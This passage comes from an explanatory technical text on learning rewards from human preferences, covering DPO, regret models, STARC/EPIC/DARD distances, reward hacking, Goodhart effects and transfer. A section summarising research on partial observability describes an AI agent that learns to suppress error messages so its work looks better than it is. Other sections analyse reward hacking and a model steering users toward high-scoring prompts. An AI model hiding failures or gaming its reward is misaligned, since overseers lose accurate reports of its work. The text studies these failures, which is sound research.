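Here π is the language model under training and π_ref is the reference, usually the same model before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the scores multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(f(x) / λ), and the two factors cancel.

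The scale does affect this solution, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. A developer who tunes λ by experiment can compensate for a scale error that is the same on every prompt. But if labellers are much more consistent about arithmetic than about poetry, the scores will have different scales on the two kinds of prompt, and no single λ can correct both.

The constant causes trouble when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose a company blocks every answer that scores below zero, or deletes the lowest-scoring tenth of a training set. The medical answer at 102 passes and the poem at −1 doesn't, but nothing in the labels justifies the difference. The problem can be easy to overlook because a trained network produces a definite score for every answer, but the overall level for each prompt comes from the network's design and the details of its training.

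Longer conversations are another hard case. If an answer influences what the user asks next, a language model trained for the total score over a conversation can gain by steering the user towards prompts with high constants. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that even one constant shared by every step can change the best behaviour when an episode can end early. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a robot that loses 1 point per step hurries there, while one that gains 1 point per step avoids the goal for as long as possible. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't distinguish the two rewards, because the constant adds the same amount to both segments.

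### Direct preference optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the undetermined constant to derive a training method. The usual procedure fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model on its scores by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

The method starts from the formula for the best policy, solved for the reward:

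r(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + λ log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But λ log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of any comparison between two answers. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂))))

with h(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). Every quantity in this expression comes from the two language models. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger adjustments where h ranks the pair wrongly.

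Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by some f(x). They prove that equivalent rewards give the same comparisons and the same best policy, and that under mild assumptions every group of equivalent rewards contains one of the form h. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0 with λ = 1. The best policy gives the answers with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The values of h are 0.38 and −0.62, which are the rewards minus log Z = 0.62. If the rewards were 101 and 100 instead, log Z would rise by 100, and the policy and h would not change.

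This resembles Rawat and Rust's reward, which is the logarithm of a person's choice probabilities, except that it adds a reference model. Both calculations give a convenient member of the group, but neither shows that it is the person's own reward.

The constants also affect training. Rafailov and colleagues explain that omitting the Z(x) term doesn't change the best policy but can give the reinforcement learning updates high variance. Earlier developers had subtracted an average score for each prompt or used a human answer as a baseline, but DPO needs neither. In a test on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from a standard reinforcement learning method. The experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, support DPO as a training method but don't test whether people choose according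 to the Bradley–Terry formula. Both DPO and methods that train a separate reward model assume that they do.

### Filling in the missing numbers

A more flexible model of noise can make the reward more ambiguous. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer a mean score and its own standard deviation, to allow for answers that people judge less consistently. Comparisons then don't determine the level of the means or the common scale of the means and standard deviations.

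The proposed remedy is to collect judgements of single answers as well. Besides comparing answers, people say whether an answer exceeds each of two fixed standards, τ₁ and τ₂. If the judgements of an answer follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, the proportion above each standard gives a value

z₁ = (r − τ₁) / s and z₂ = (r − τ₂) / s

Two equations are enough to solve for r and s. Suppose the standards are set at 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements put an answer above the lower one and 50% put it above the higher one. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean r and the standard deviation s are both about 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two such standards determine both quantities for every answer that the data cover, and recovers them in a simulation.

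Because the standards stay the same from prompt to prompt, the anchors also supply the missing constants. Unlike the economists' anchor, which was an assumption that no data could contradict, these anchors are additional observations. They still depend on people applying "good enough" in the same way to a poem and a medical answer, which seems a strong assumption.

Another option is to accept the ambiguity and plan for it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust method for cases where several rewards fit the demonstrations or comparisons. It describes this partial identifiability as the main obstacle to using learned rewards for anything beyond imitation and reward design.

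No anchor helps if the comparison model misrepresents where the choices come from. If 60% of the choices favour answer A over answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.41, whether every labeller chooses A 60% of the time or 60% of labellers always choose A and the rest always choose B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the fitted reward as a hidden rule for weighing people's interests, and notes that DPO has the same problem because it includes no theory of whose preferences count. The formula can also be wrong for a single labeller's choices.

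### Judging by regret

In one short clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In another, the car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The total reward within the first clip is higher, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash hasn't happened yet in the first. Most people would surely prefer the second clip.

Knox and colleagues use this example to argue that people judge the quality of decisions. In place of summed reward, they propose regret, which for a segment of behaviour is the total value lost through bad choices:

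regret = Σ_t ( V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) )

V*(s) is the value of the best action in state s. Optimal behaviour has zero regret, and any mistake increases it. The probability of preferring a segment follows the same logistic formula as before, with negative regret in place of reward.

Unlimited comparisons based on regret provably determine the set of optimal policies, whether or not the judgments are noisy. Comparisons based on summed reward lack this guarantee if the judge makes no mistakes or if episodes can vary in length. They also lack it when segments are one step long and the discount factor is unknown, because a single step gives no information about how the person weighs later rewards.

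To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move also cost a small amount. The subjects then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

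They measured how well each model predicted choices it hadn't seen, using a loss where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, so the models assigned the subjects' answers average probabilities of roughly 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but both models are far from accurate. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, preferences still depended on how much each drive improved or worsened the van's prospects, which summed reward ignores.

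With small training sets, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted with the summed-reward model, but with large sets both models reached it. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons to help the summed-reward model; without them, that model did worse than random driving. The game was simple enough for subjects to learn its rules, though the researchers deliberately made the best route hard to find. The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they judge work they couldn't do themselves.

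Using the wrong one of these models need not be disastrous. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a 2024 result that fitting summed reward to regret-based choices recovers the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). On average over next states,

Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′) ] − V*(s)

which is the true reward after potential shaping with V* as the potential. In the original environment, with discounting and no early endings, it therefore ranks all policies correctly. The same paper also tries to change the people instead of the model, for instance by training them to judge in the way an algorithm assumes.

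The two models agree when a judge compares two single answers from a language model. Both answers start from the same prompt and end the episode, so their later prospects don't differ. The distinction matters in a long conversation or a task with many steps, where a judge may see only part of the work.

### Judging what one can see

Someone who evaluates behaviour perfectly can still be wrong about what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a person who sees only some of an AI system's actions and relies on her beliefs about the rest. When she compares two records, she compares the expected rewards of what she believes happened in each. A standard algorithm assumes that she saw everything, so it learns how good the behaviour looks to her, rather than how good it is.

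One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software while a user reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log might mean either that an installation failed or that the agent never attempted one. Suppose, for illustration, that a working installation is worth 6 points, a visible failure −3, a hidden failure −4 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. Attempts that leave errors visible are then worth 1.5 points on average, and attempts that suppress them are worth 1.

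The user thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log is a hidden failure, so she values it at −0.4. To her, hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 2.8. With unlimited comparisons, the algorithm learns to hide errors. It would learn not to hide them only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 75%.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the learned policy with a truly optimal one. In deceptive inflation, the learned policy looks better to the person than the optimal one does, and makes her overestimate its results by more. In overjustification, the learned policy gives up real reward to keep her from underestimating its results, for example by filling the log with details she doesn't want. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if each state always produces the same observation, the learned policy is not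 truly optimal, and the optimal policy doesn't look best to her.

The proof uses the fact that the learned policy has a higher apparent reward and a lower true reward than the optimal policy, so its apparent reward exceeds its true reward by a larger amount. This excess equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, so the person must overestimate the learned policy more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues extend the result to DPO, since it learns from the same judgements.

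Knowing the person's beliefs would help, but it would not always be enough to identify the reward. Her comparisons stay the same if total reward changes by an amount that averages to zero under her beliefs for every observation. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The comparisons determine only her average reward over the two cases, so a reward that strongly favours suppressing errors can fit them perfectly. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is optimal.

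In four small tests with a simulated judge, the standard method never found the optimal policy. A version given the judge's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck because the data had left the reward ambiguous. These tests check the mathematics in simple cases and don't measure how often real training produces deception. On that question, Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and others and by Wen and others, which found deceptive behaviour when human evaluators had incomplete information or limited time.

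Lang and colleagues also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Even approximating people's beliefs is difficult, because beliefs differ between people and nobody forms one about every detail of a complex computer system. The researchers suggest modelling what people expect about the few features they care about.

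## When is an inferred reward close enough to the true one?

With limited data and an imperfect behavioural model, an algorithm will rarely find a reward that ranks every policy correctly, so a developer needs to know whether the error matters. This requires a measure of distance between rewards that is small when optimising the inferred reward loses little true reward. The numerical difference between two rewards does not have this property.

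### Why numerical distance fails

Suppose a woman has lunch at the same canteen every day, and a robot fetches her soup, pasta or stew. This is a decision problem with one state and three actions, so a reward is a list of three numbers. The list (3, 0, 0) means she values soup at 3 points and the other dishes at 0. The list (103, 100, 100) adds 100 points to every lunch. The Euclidean distance between the lists (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 173, yet both give the same ranking of policies. Potential shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential of −1,000 produces the extra 100 points, since 0.9 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 100.

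The lists (0.01, 0, 0) and (−0.01, 0, 0) are only 0.02 apart, but they rank all policies in opposite orders. A robot that follows the second never brings soup, the dish she prefers.

Researchers have usually evaluated a learned reward by training a policy on it and scoring that policy under the true reward, rather than comparing the two rewards directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method. It is slow, and a low score may result from poor training rather than a poor reward. A high score can also be misleading. In the paper's example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and scores well, although it would choose C, the user's least favourite option, whenever A was unavailable.

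### Building the STARC distance

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) propose STARC (standardised reward comparison), a family of distances that compare two rewards after converting both to a standard form.

The calculation begins by removing potential shaping and S′-redistribution, the two kinds of change that leave every policy's rank alone. Pick any fixed policy π, work out its value V^π(s) in each state, and replace the reward with

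c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γ V^π(S′) ] − V^π(s)

where the expectation runs over the possible next states S′. Taking the average removes S′-redistribution. The V^π terms remove shaping, because a potential Φ lowers the value of each state by Φ and the two changes cancel.

If π chooses dishes at random in the canteen example, the formula amounts to subtracting the average reward from each reward. The lists (3, 0, 0) and (103, 100, 100) have averages of 1 and 101, so both become (2, −1, −1).

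Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the ranking either, so the next step divides each list by its Euclidean length. Dividing (2, −1, −1) by its length, √6, gives (0.82, −0.41, −0.41). A reward that has become zero everywhere stays as it is. The last step halves the Euclidean distance between the two standardised lists, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1.

| True reward | Learned reward | Numerical distance | STARC distance | Worst possible loss |
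|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | (103, 100, 100) | 173 | 0 | 0% |
| (0.01, 0, 0) | (−0.01, 0, 0) | 0.02 | 1 | 100% |
| (3, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.35 | 67% |

The last column gives the largest share of the available true reward that the robot can lose by moving to a policy that scores at least as well under the learned reward. The 67% loss is possible even though soup is the best dish under both rewards in that row. Suppose the robot now brings soup two days in three and stew on the third, which earns it an average of 2 points a day under either reward. If it switches to pasta every day, it still earns 2 points under the learned reward but none under the true one. The robot would end up bringing soup if it were fully trained on the learned reward, but it might not if training stopped early.

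### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss. In symbols, there must be a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the regret under the true reward R₁. The bracket on the right is the gap between the best and worst possible scores, so the formula expresses regret as a fraction of that gap. It covers a move between any two policies, including from the best policy under R₁ to the best policy under the learned reward.

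A distance is complete if a small loss also requires a small distance. For every pair of rewards, some move of this kind must cause a loss of at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂), where L is a fixed positive constant. Without completeness, a distance could place two rewards far apart even when confusing them does no harm. In the canteen, the worst loss divided by the distance is 1 for the opposite rewards and 1.9 for the pair in the last row. Soundness sets an upper bound on this ratio for all pairs of rewards, and completeness sets a lower bound.

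Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The reason for the agreement is short. Write W for the worst possible loss as a share of what was at stake. If d and d′ are both sound and complete, then

L d ≤ W ≤ U d and L′ d′ ≤ W ≤ U′ d′

It follows that d is between L′/U and U′/L times d′, so neither distance can be small while the other is large.

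Skalse and colleagues describe this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the difference between rewards. That is fair if constant factors don't matter. The theorems show only that such constants exist for a given environment, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any fixed percentage of lost reward. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, and concern the worst case, which Skalse and colleagues call a fairly strong standard.

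### EPIC and DARD

Two earlier distances lacked one or both guarantees. Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, short for "equivalent-policy invariant comparison", which they believed to be the first method for evaluating a reward quantitatively without training a policy. It removes shaping with the formula

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S, A, S′) ]

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws. The average reward for leaving a state serves as an estimate of its potential. EPIC then takes a chosen collection of steps, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards on those steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which also runs from 0 to 1.

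The formula contains no transition probabilities, so one EPIC distance can apply to many environments. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using the policy that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K is the largest factor by which any step is more common under the two optimal policies than in the coverage distribution.

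Skalse and colleagues object to the term ‖R‖ in the regret bound. Suppose a commuter's reward function gives a million points for teleporting. ‖R‖ is then very large, although no policy can earn those points. The bound can therefore exceed the difference in return between the best and worst policies, even when the EPIC distance is small. For this reason EPIC isn't sound in their sense. It isn't complete either, because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no reward distance can guarantee a positive minimum regret in all environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy may earn the same return, and the regret is then zero for any pair of rewards.

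Impossible steps also cause a practical problem. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates a learned reward on events such as a home robot teleporting across a room. The reward's values for such events are arbitrary because nothing like them occurs in the training data. The paper's alternative, DARD ("dynamics-aware reward distance"), draws the next states from a model of the environment.

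Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances, EPIC and DARD, on a simulated robot arm. They compared a reward from a network fitted directly to correct scores with one from a network trained on comparisons. Policies trained on the first reward earned 82 points, the same as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on the second earned 33. With steps drawn from random behaviour, EPIC wrongly placed the better reward further from the true one, at 0.182 against 0.165 for the worse reward. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064. They also found that DARD works poorly where neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison.

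Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD, and the distance can still depend on rewards for impossible steps. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a loop, where every action leads to the next state. Two rewards that are zero on every possible step in this loop can still have a positive DARD distance, because the last term of the formula may combine states that never follow each other.

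Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of rewards, and measured how closely each distance correlated with the regret between optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance built in the same way. Measuring length by summed absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC figure to 0.873. STARC's improvement over EPIC and DARD is clear but modest, and small random environments suit a method that needs transition probabilities or samples from them.

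The results were much weaker in a continuous environment, the same kind of simulated arm. Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples and did not halve it, so the scale ran from 0 to 2. The estimate was about 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates put the test rewards in the expected order, and Skalse and colleagues consider this enough for ranking them. But an estimate that can be 0.90 for a perfect reward cannot guarantee low regret. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC also depends on sampling in large environments, because calculating it exactly requires the reward of every transition.

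All of these distances are also limited because computing them requires the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. A developer without it can only check how well the learned reward fits the data.

### Is a low error on the data enough?

Fluri and others' 2025 paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, is about learned rewards that fit the data well but are unsafe to optimise. The canteen example shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman has eaten stew on one day in a thousand and split the other days evenly between soup and pasta. Her true reward is (1, 0, −10) because stew makes her ill, but an algorithm has learned (1, 0, 10), perhaps because someone mislabelled the only stew day.

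The average error on the data is only 20/1,000 = 0.02 points a day, but a robot that optimises the learned reward brings stew every day, and the woman gets −10 points instead of 1. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.996, so they are almost exact opposites.

A guarantee does exist, but it depends on coverage. Let ε be the average error on the data, and suppose a policy takes no step more than K times as often as the data contain it. Its average error per step is then at most Kε. Applying this to the truly optimal policy and to the one that is optimal under the learned reward gives

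regret ≤ 2 K ε / (1 − γ)

If K is fixed, the regret shrinks to zero as the fit improves. But in the canteen example, K is 1,000 for a policy of daily stew, so the error in that policy's score is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 points a day, the largest error the bound allows. The same factor K appears in Gleave and colleagues' regret bound for EPIC.

Training tends to make K large. An optimiser selects actions with a high learned reward, which can be high because the action is good or because the algorithm has overestimated its reward. Large errors are most likely to remain where data are scarce, since they add little to the average error there. Optimisation therefore shifts the policy towards rare actions whose learned reward is too high.

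Gleave and colleagues built a reward, called Mirage, that exploits this weakness. In their simulated maze, an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On steps from random behaviour, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 and a good learned reward's was 0.036, so Mirage appeared better. But agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the good learned reward and −5.2 for the true one. Steps from a mixture of random and expert behaviour included the spot often enough to raise Mirage's distance to 0.397.

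Mirage was designed to mislead, but a similar failure occurred without such a design. Gleave and colleagues also trained rewards with adversarial IRL, which trains a policy alongside the reward. In one version, that policy scored −5.4, close to the best possible, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3. They suggest that the reward was reasonable for the steps the original policy took but wrong for the different steps the new one took.

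### What a penalty for leaving the data repairs

The Kullback–Leibler penalty used in language-model training keeps a policy close to a reference policy. In the canteen example, the reference can be the woman's own past choices. The table shows the best policy for several values of the penalty weight λ.

| Policy | Share of stew | True points per day |
|---|---|---|
| Past choices | 0.1% | 0.49 |
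| Trained with λ = 1 | 92% | −9.17 |
| Trained with λ = 2 | 10% | −0.45 |
| Trained with λ = 5 | 0.7% | 0.48 |
| Trained with λ = 10 | 0.3% | 0.50 |

Bringing stew every day incurs a penalty of λ × log 1,000, or about 6.9λ. With λ = 1, that is less than the apparent gain of 9 points over soup, so the robot still brings stew on most days. A stronger penalty prevents the disaster, but it also prevents nearly all improvement. Soup every day would earn 1 point, but the robot earns no more than about 0.50 at any value of λ. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit an error in the reward but doesn't correct the error. A developer would have to know how large the error is to choose λ well.

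The example also fits a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and others. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the learned reward must be correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and hacking occurs when the optimal policy for the learned reward does worse than the reference policy under the true reward. On the woman's past choices, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.43, yet stew every day is far worse under the true reward than what she ate before, so a correlation of this size on ordinary behaviour does not rule out hacking.

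### Rewards that never conflict

An incomplete learned reward would still be harmless if raising it never lowered the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is possible. It calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A learned reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A learned reward that counts the attic and the bedroom seems safe, because a higher learned score never comes with a lower true score, whichever rooms the robot cleans.

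This safety is lost if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, and another cleans only the attic on half of all days and does nothing on the rest. The attic policy scores higher under the learned reward, by 0.5 to 0, but the kitchen policy scores higher under the true reward, by 1 to 0.5.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that this always happens. When all policies are allowed, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them scores every policy the same. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's score is a weighted sum:

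J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a)

where η(s, a), the occupancy measure, is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Each reward therefore increases steadily in one direction through the space of occupancy measures. If two rewards increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, since those policies still leave room for a small step in every direction. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, by contrast, there is always some reward that never conflicts with the true one, although it ranks the policies differently and isn't indifferent to all of them.

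The paper concludes that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim about hackability better than the claim about safety, because it shows that a conflicting pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. The paper acknowledges that its definition is arguably too strict. A reward for washing dishes conflicts with human values if it gives no credit for a policy that solves climate change, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to come across that policy. The STARC theorems also show that the worst conflict is small when the distance between the rewards is small, although conflict disappears completely only when the distance is zero or one reward values all policies equally.

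### When further optimisation lowers the true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such a conflict occurs in training. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that training on an imperfect reward will first increase the true reward and later reduce it.

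The researchers ran experiments in grid worlds, cliff walks, branching trees and random environments. In each environment they drew two random rewards, treated one as true, and blended the other into it in varying proportions to make a series of imperfect rewards. They then optimised each imperfect reward increasingly hard and measured the score on the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true score rose and then fell. A fall was more likely when the imperfect reward was further from the true one. The 19.3% figure counts falls of any size and comes from random rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often rewards learned from people would fail this way.

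Karwowski and colleagues attribute the fall to the shape of the set of possible occupancy measures, which has flat sides and corners. In the canteen example, suppose the true reward is (3, 2, 0), the learned reward is (2, 3, 0), and the robot starts by choosing dishes at random. The steepest way to raise the learned reward is to cut back on stew and bring more pasta and a little more soup. When stew reaches zero, the robot brings soup on 40% of days and pasta on 60%, and the true score has risen from 1.67 to 2.4. From there, the robot can raise the learned reward further only by replacing soup with pasta, and by the time it brings only pasta, the true score has fallen to 2.

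Optimisation first steers away from stew, which is a large gain under both rewards. After that, only the choice between soup and pasta is left, and the rewards disagree about it. Karwowski and colleagues cite a similar result from outside toy environments. In 2023 work by Gao and others, language models trained against a learned reward showed the same rise and fall, which was less steep when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

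This explanation leads to a rule for when to stop. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the true and learned rewards after removing the parts that don't affect the ranking. Training should stop when

gain in learned score / distance moved < sin(θ) × ‖learned reward‖

with the distance measured between occupancy measures and the learned reward in its reduced form. Below that threshold, some reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued. In the canteen, the real angle is 38° and the reduced learned reward has length 2.16, so the threshold is 1.34. Cutting back on stew gains 2.16 per unit of distance, while replacing soup with pasta gains only 0.71. The rule stops the robot at 40% soup and 60% pasta, the best point on its path.

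In the experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Without the rule, true reward still never fell in four cases out of five, so stopping early often lost reward without preventing a fall. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

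The rule also needs a value for θ, which is a distance from the unknown true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from costly expert judgements of the true reward. An overestimate only makes the rule stop training too soon, but with an underestimate the policy can, in the worst case, lose as much as it would have with no stopping rule.

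## Does an inferred reward still work when the environment changes?

A reward that ranks every policy correctly in the environment where an algorithm learned it can rank them wrongly in another environment. This is a serious limitation because people usually infer a reward to use it in a new environment. If the environment will stay the same, copying the behaviour is easier and requires no theory of what the person wants.

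Rawat and Rust illustrate this with Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had varied too little for past data to show directly how drivers would respond to a lower one. In 2022, Gillingham and others inferred drivers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded under the high tax, then simulated other tax rates. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

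Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that demonstrations often come from a simulator, but the robot has to work in the real world, where a copied policy can fail.

### Changes that do no harm

Suppose an observer knows that a driver is Boltzmann-rational, knows her β, and has identified her reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The city then introduces a toll on one road, which lowers her reward for taking it by 2 points. If the observer subtracts 2 points for that step from every reward that fits her behaviour, the differences between those rewards don't change, so they still rank all policies identically. The same reasoning applies to a road closure or a different starting point.

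Optimal behaviour doesn't give this protection. In the two-state world, suppose two people each earn 1 point for going from A to B, and the second also loses 100 points for staying in B. Both always move between the states. If they then start to lose 1 point for leaving B, the first should settle in B, while the second should keep moving.

### The transfer theorems

Changes to the transition probabilities or the discount factor are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate proved that if the transition probabilities in the new environment differ in even one state, the rewards that fit the observed behaviour include pairs whose STARC distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1, the distance between exact opposites. The theorem holds for any observed behaviour and for every behavioural model in which S′-redistribution leaves the policy unchanged, including the three standard models.

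They proved the same result for the discount factor, with potential shaping in place of S′-redistribution. The only extra condition is that the person's actions have some effect on what happens next.

The distance of 1 is between two rewards that both fit the person's behaviour, and neither has to be her own. But if two rewards are almost exact opposites, her own reward must be at an angle of about 90° or more to at least one of them, which is a STARC distance of at least about 0.71. So unless she is indifferent between all policies, some reward fits her behaviour perfectly and is badly wrong in the new environment.

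### A slightly different discount factor

In the two-state world with a discount factor of 0.90, the reward for going from A to B rises from 1 to 91 when B is given a potential of 100. Going from B to A now earns −100, staying in B earns −10, and staying in A still earns 0. The table compares the value of each action in B under the original and shaped rewards.

| Action in B | Original, γ = 0.90 | Shaped, γ = 0.90 | Original, γ = 0.89 | Shaped, γ = 0.89 |
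|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 4.737 | −95.263 | 4.281 | −91.019 |
| Stay | 4.263 | −95.737 | 3.810 | −90.909 |

Going is better in every column except the last. At 0.89, a machine that plans with the shaped reward goes from A to B once and stays there. It earns 1 point of true reward, compared with 4.81 for going every time.

The loan that a potential amounts to is fair at only one discount factor. Arriving in B brings an extra 90 points and a debt of 100 on the next step. At 0.90 that debt is worth 90, but at 0.89 it is worth only 89, so every arrival makes a profit of 1 point. In general,

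γ₁ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γ₂ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (γ₁ − γ₂) Φ(s′)

where γ₁ is the old discount factor and γ₂ the new one. The part in square brackets is ordinary potential shaping at the new discount factor and does no harm. The rest is a spurious reward for reaching states with high potential.

In the example, staying in B collects the spurious point on every step. Going back and forth collects 2 points on every second step, one real and one spurious. Both average 1 point per step, but someone in B gets the first point sooner by staying, so staying is better.

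### Slightly different odds

As an example involving transition probabilities, suppose an action has two outcomes, each with probability 0.5. One person gets 1 point from either outcome, while another gets 11 points from one and −9 from the other. Both average 1 point from the action, so they behave alike.

Now let the probabilities change to 0.49 and 0.51. The action is still worth 1 to the first person, but to the second it is worth

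0.49 × 11 + 0.51 × (−9) = 0.80

If a safe alternative is worth 0.9 to both people, the first should still take the gamble and the second should not. Confusing the two people loses only 0.1 points here, but the loss grows with the spread between the outcomes. For someone whose outcomes are worth 101 and −99, the gamble is now worth −1, so a machine that believes both outcomes are worth 1 would take it and leave her 1.9 points worse off than the safe alternative would.

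Skalse and Abate give an example on a grid with slippery ground. Someone who tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point. If the signs are reversed for moves to the left, the two rewards produce the same behaviour on slippery ground. Dry ground changes the odds a lot, because every step goes straight. A walker there goes right under the first reward and left under the second, even though none of the point values is large.

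A new environment can also open up steps that were impossible in the old one, and earlier behaviour provides no evidence about their rewards.

### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems describe a worst case, which requires very large hidden rewards when the environment changes only slightly. In the two-state world, staying in B becomes better when (γ₁ − γ₂) Φ(B) is greater than γ₂. The thresholds below are for an initial discount factor of 0.9.

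| New discount factor | Potential at B above which staying is better |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 |
| 0.89 | 89 |
| 0.899 | 899 |
| 0.8999 | 8,999 |

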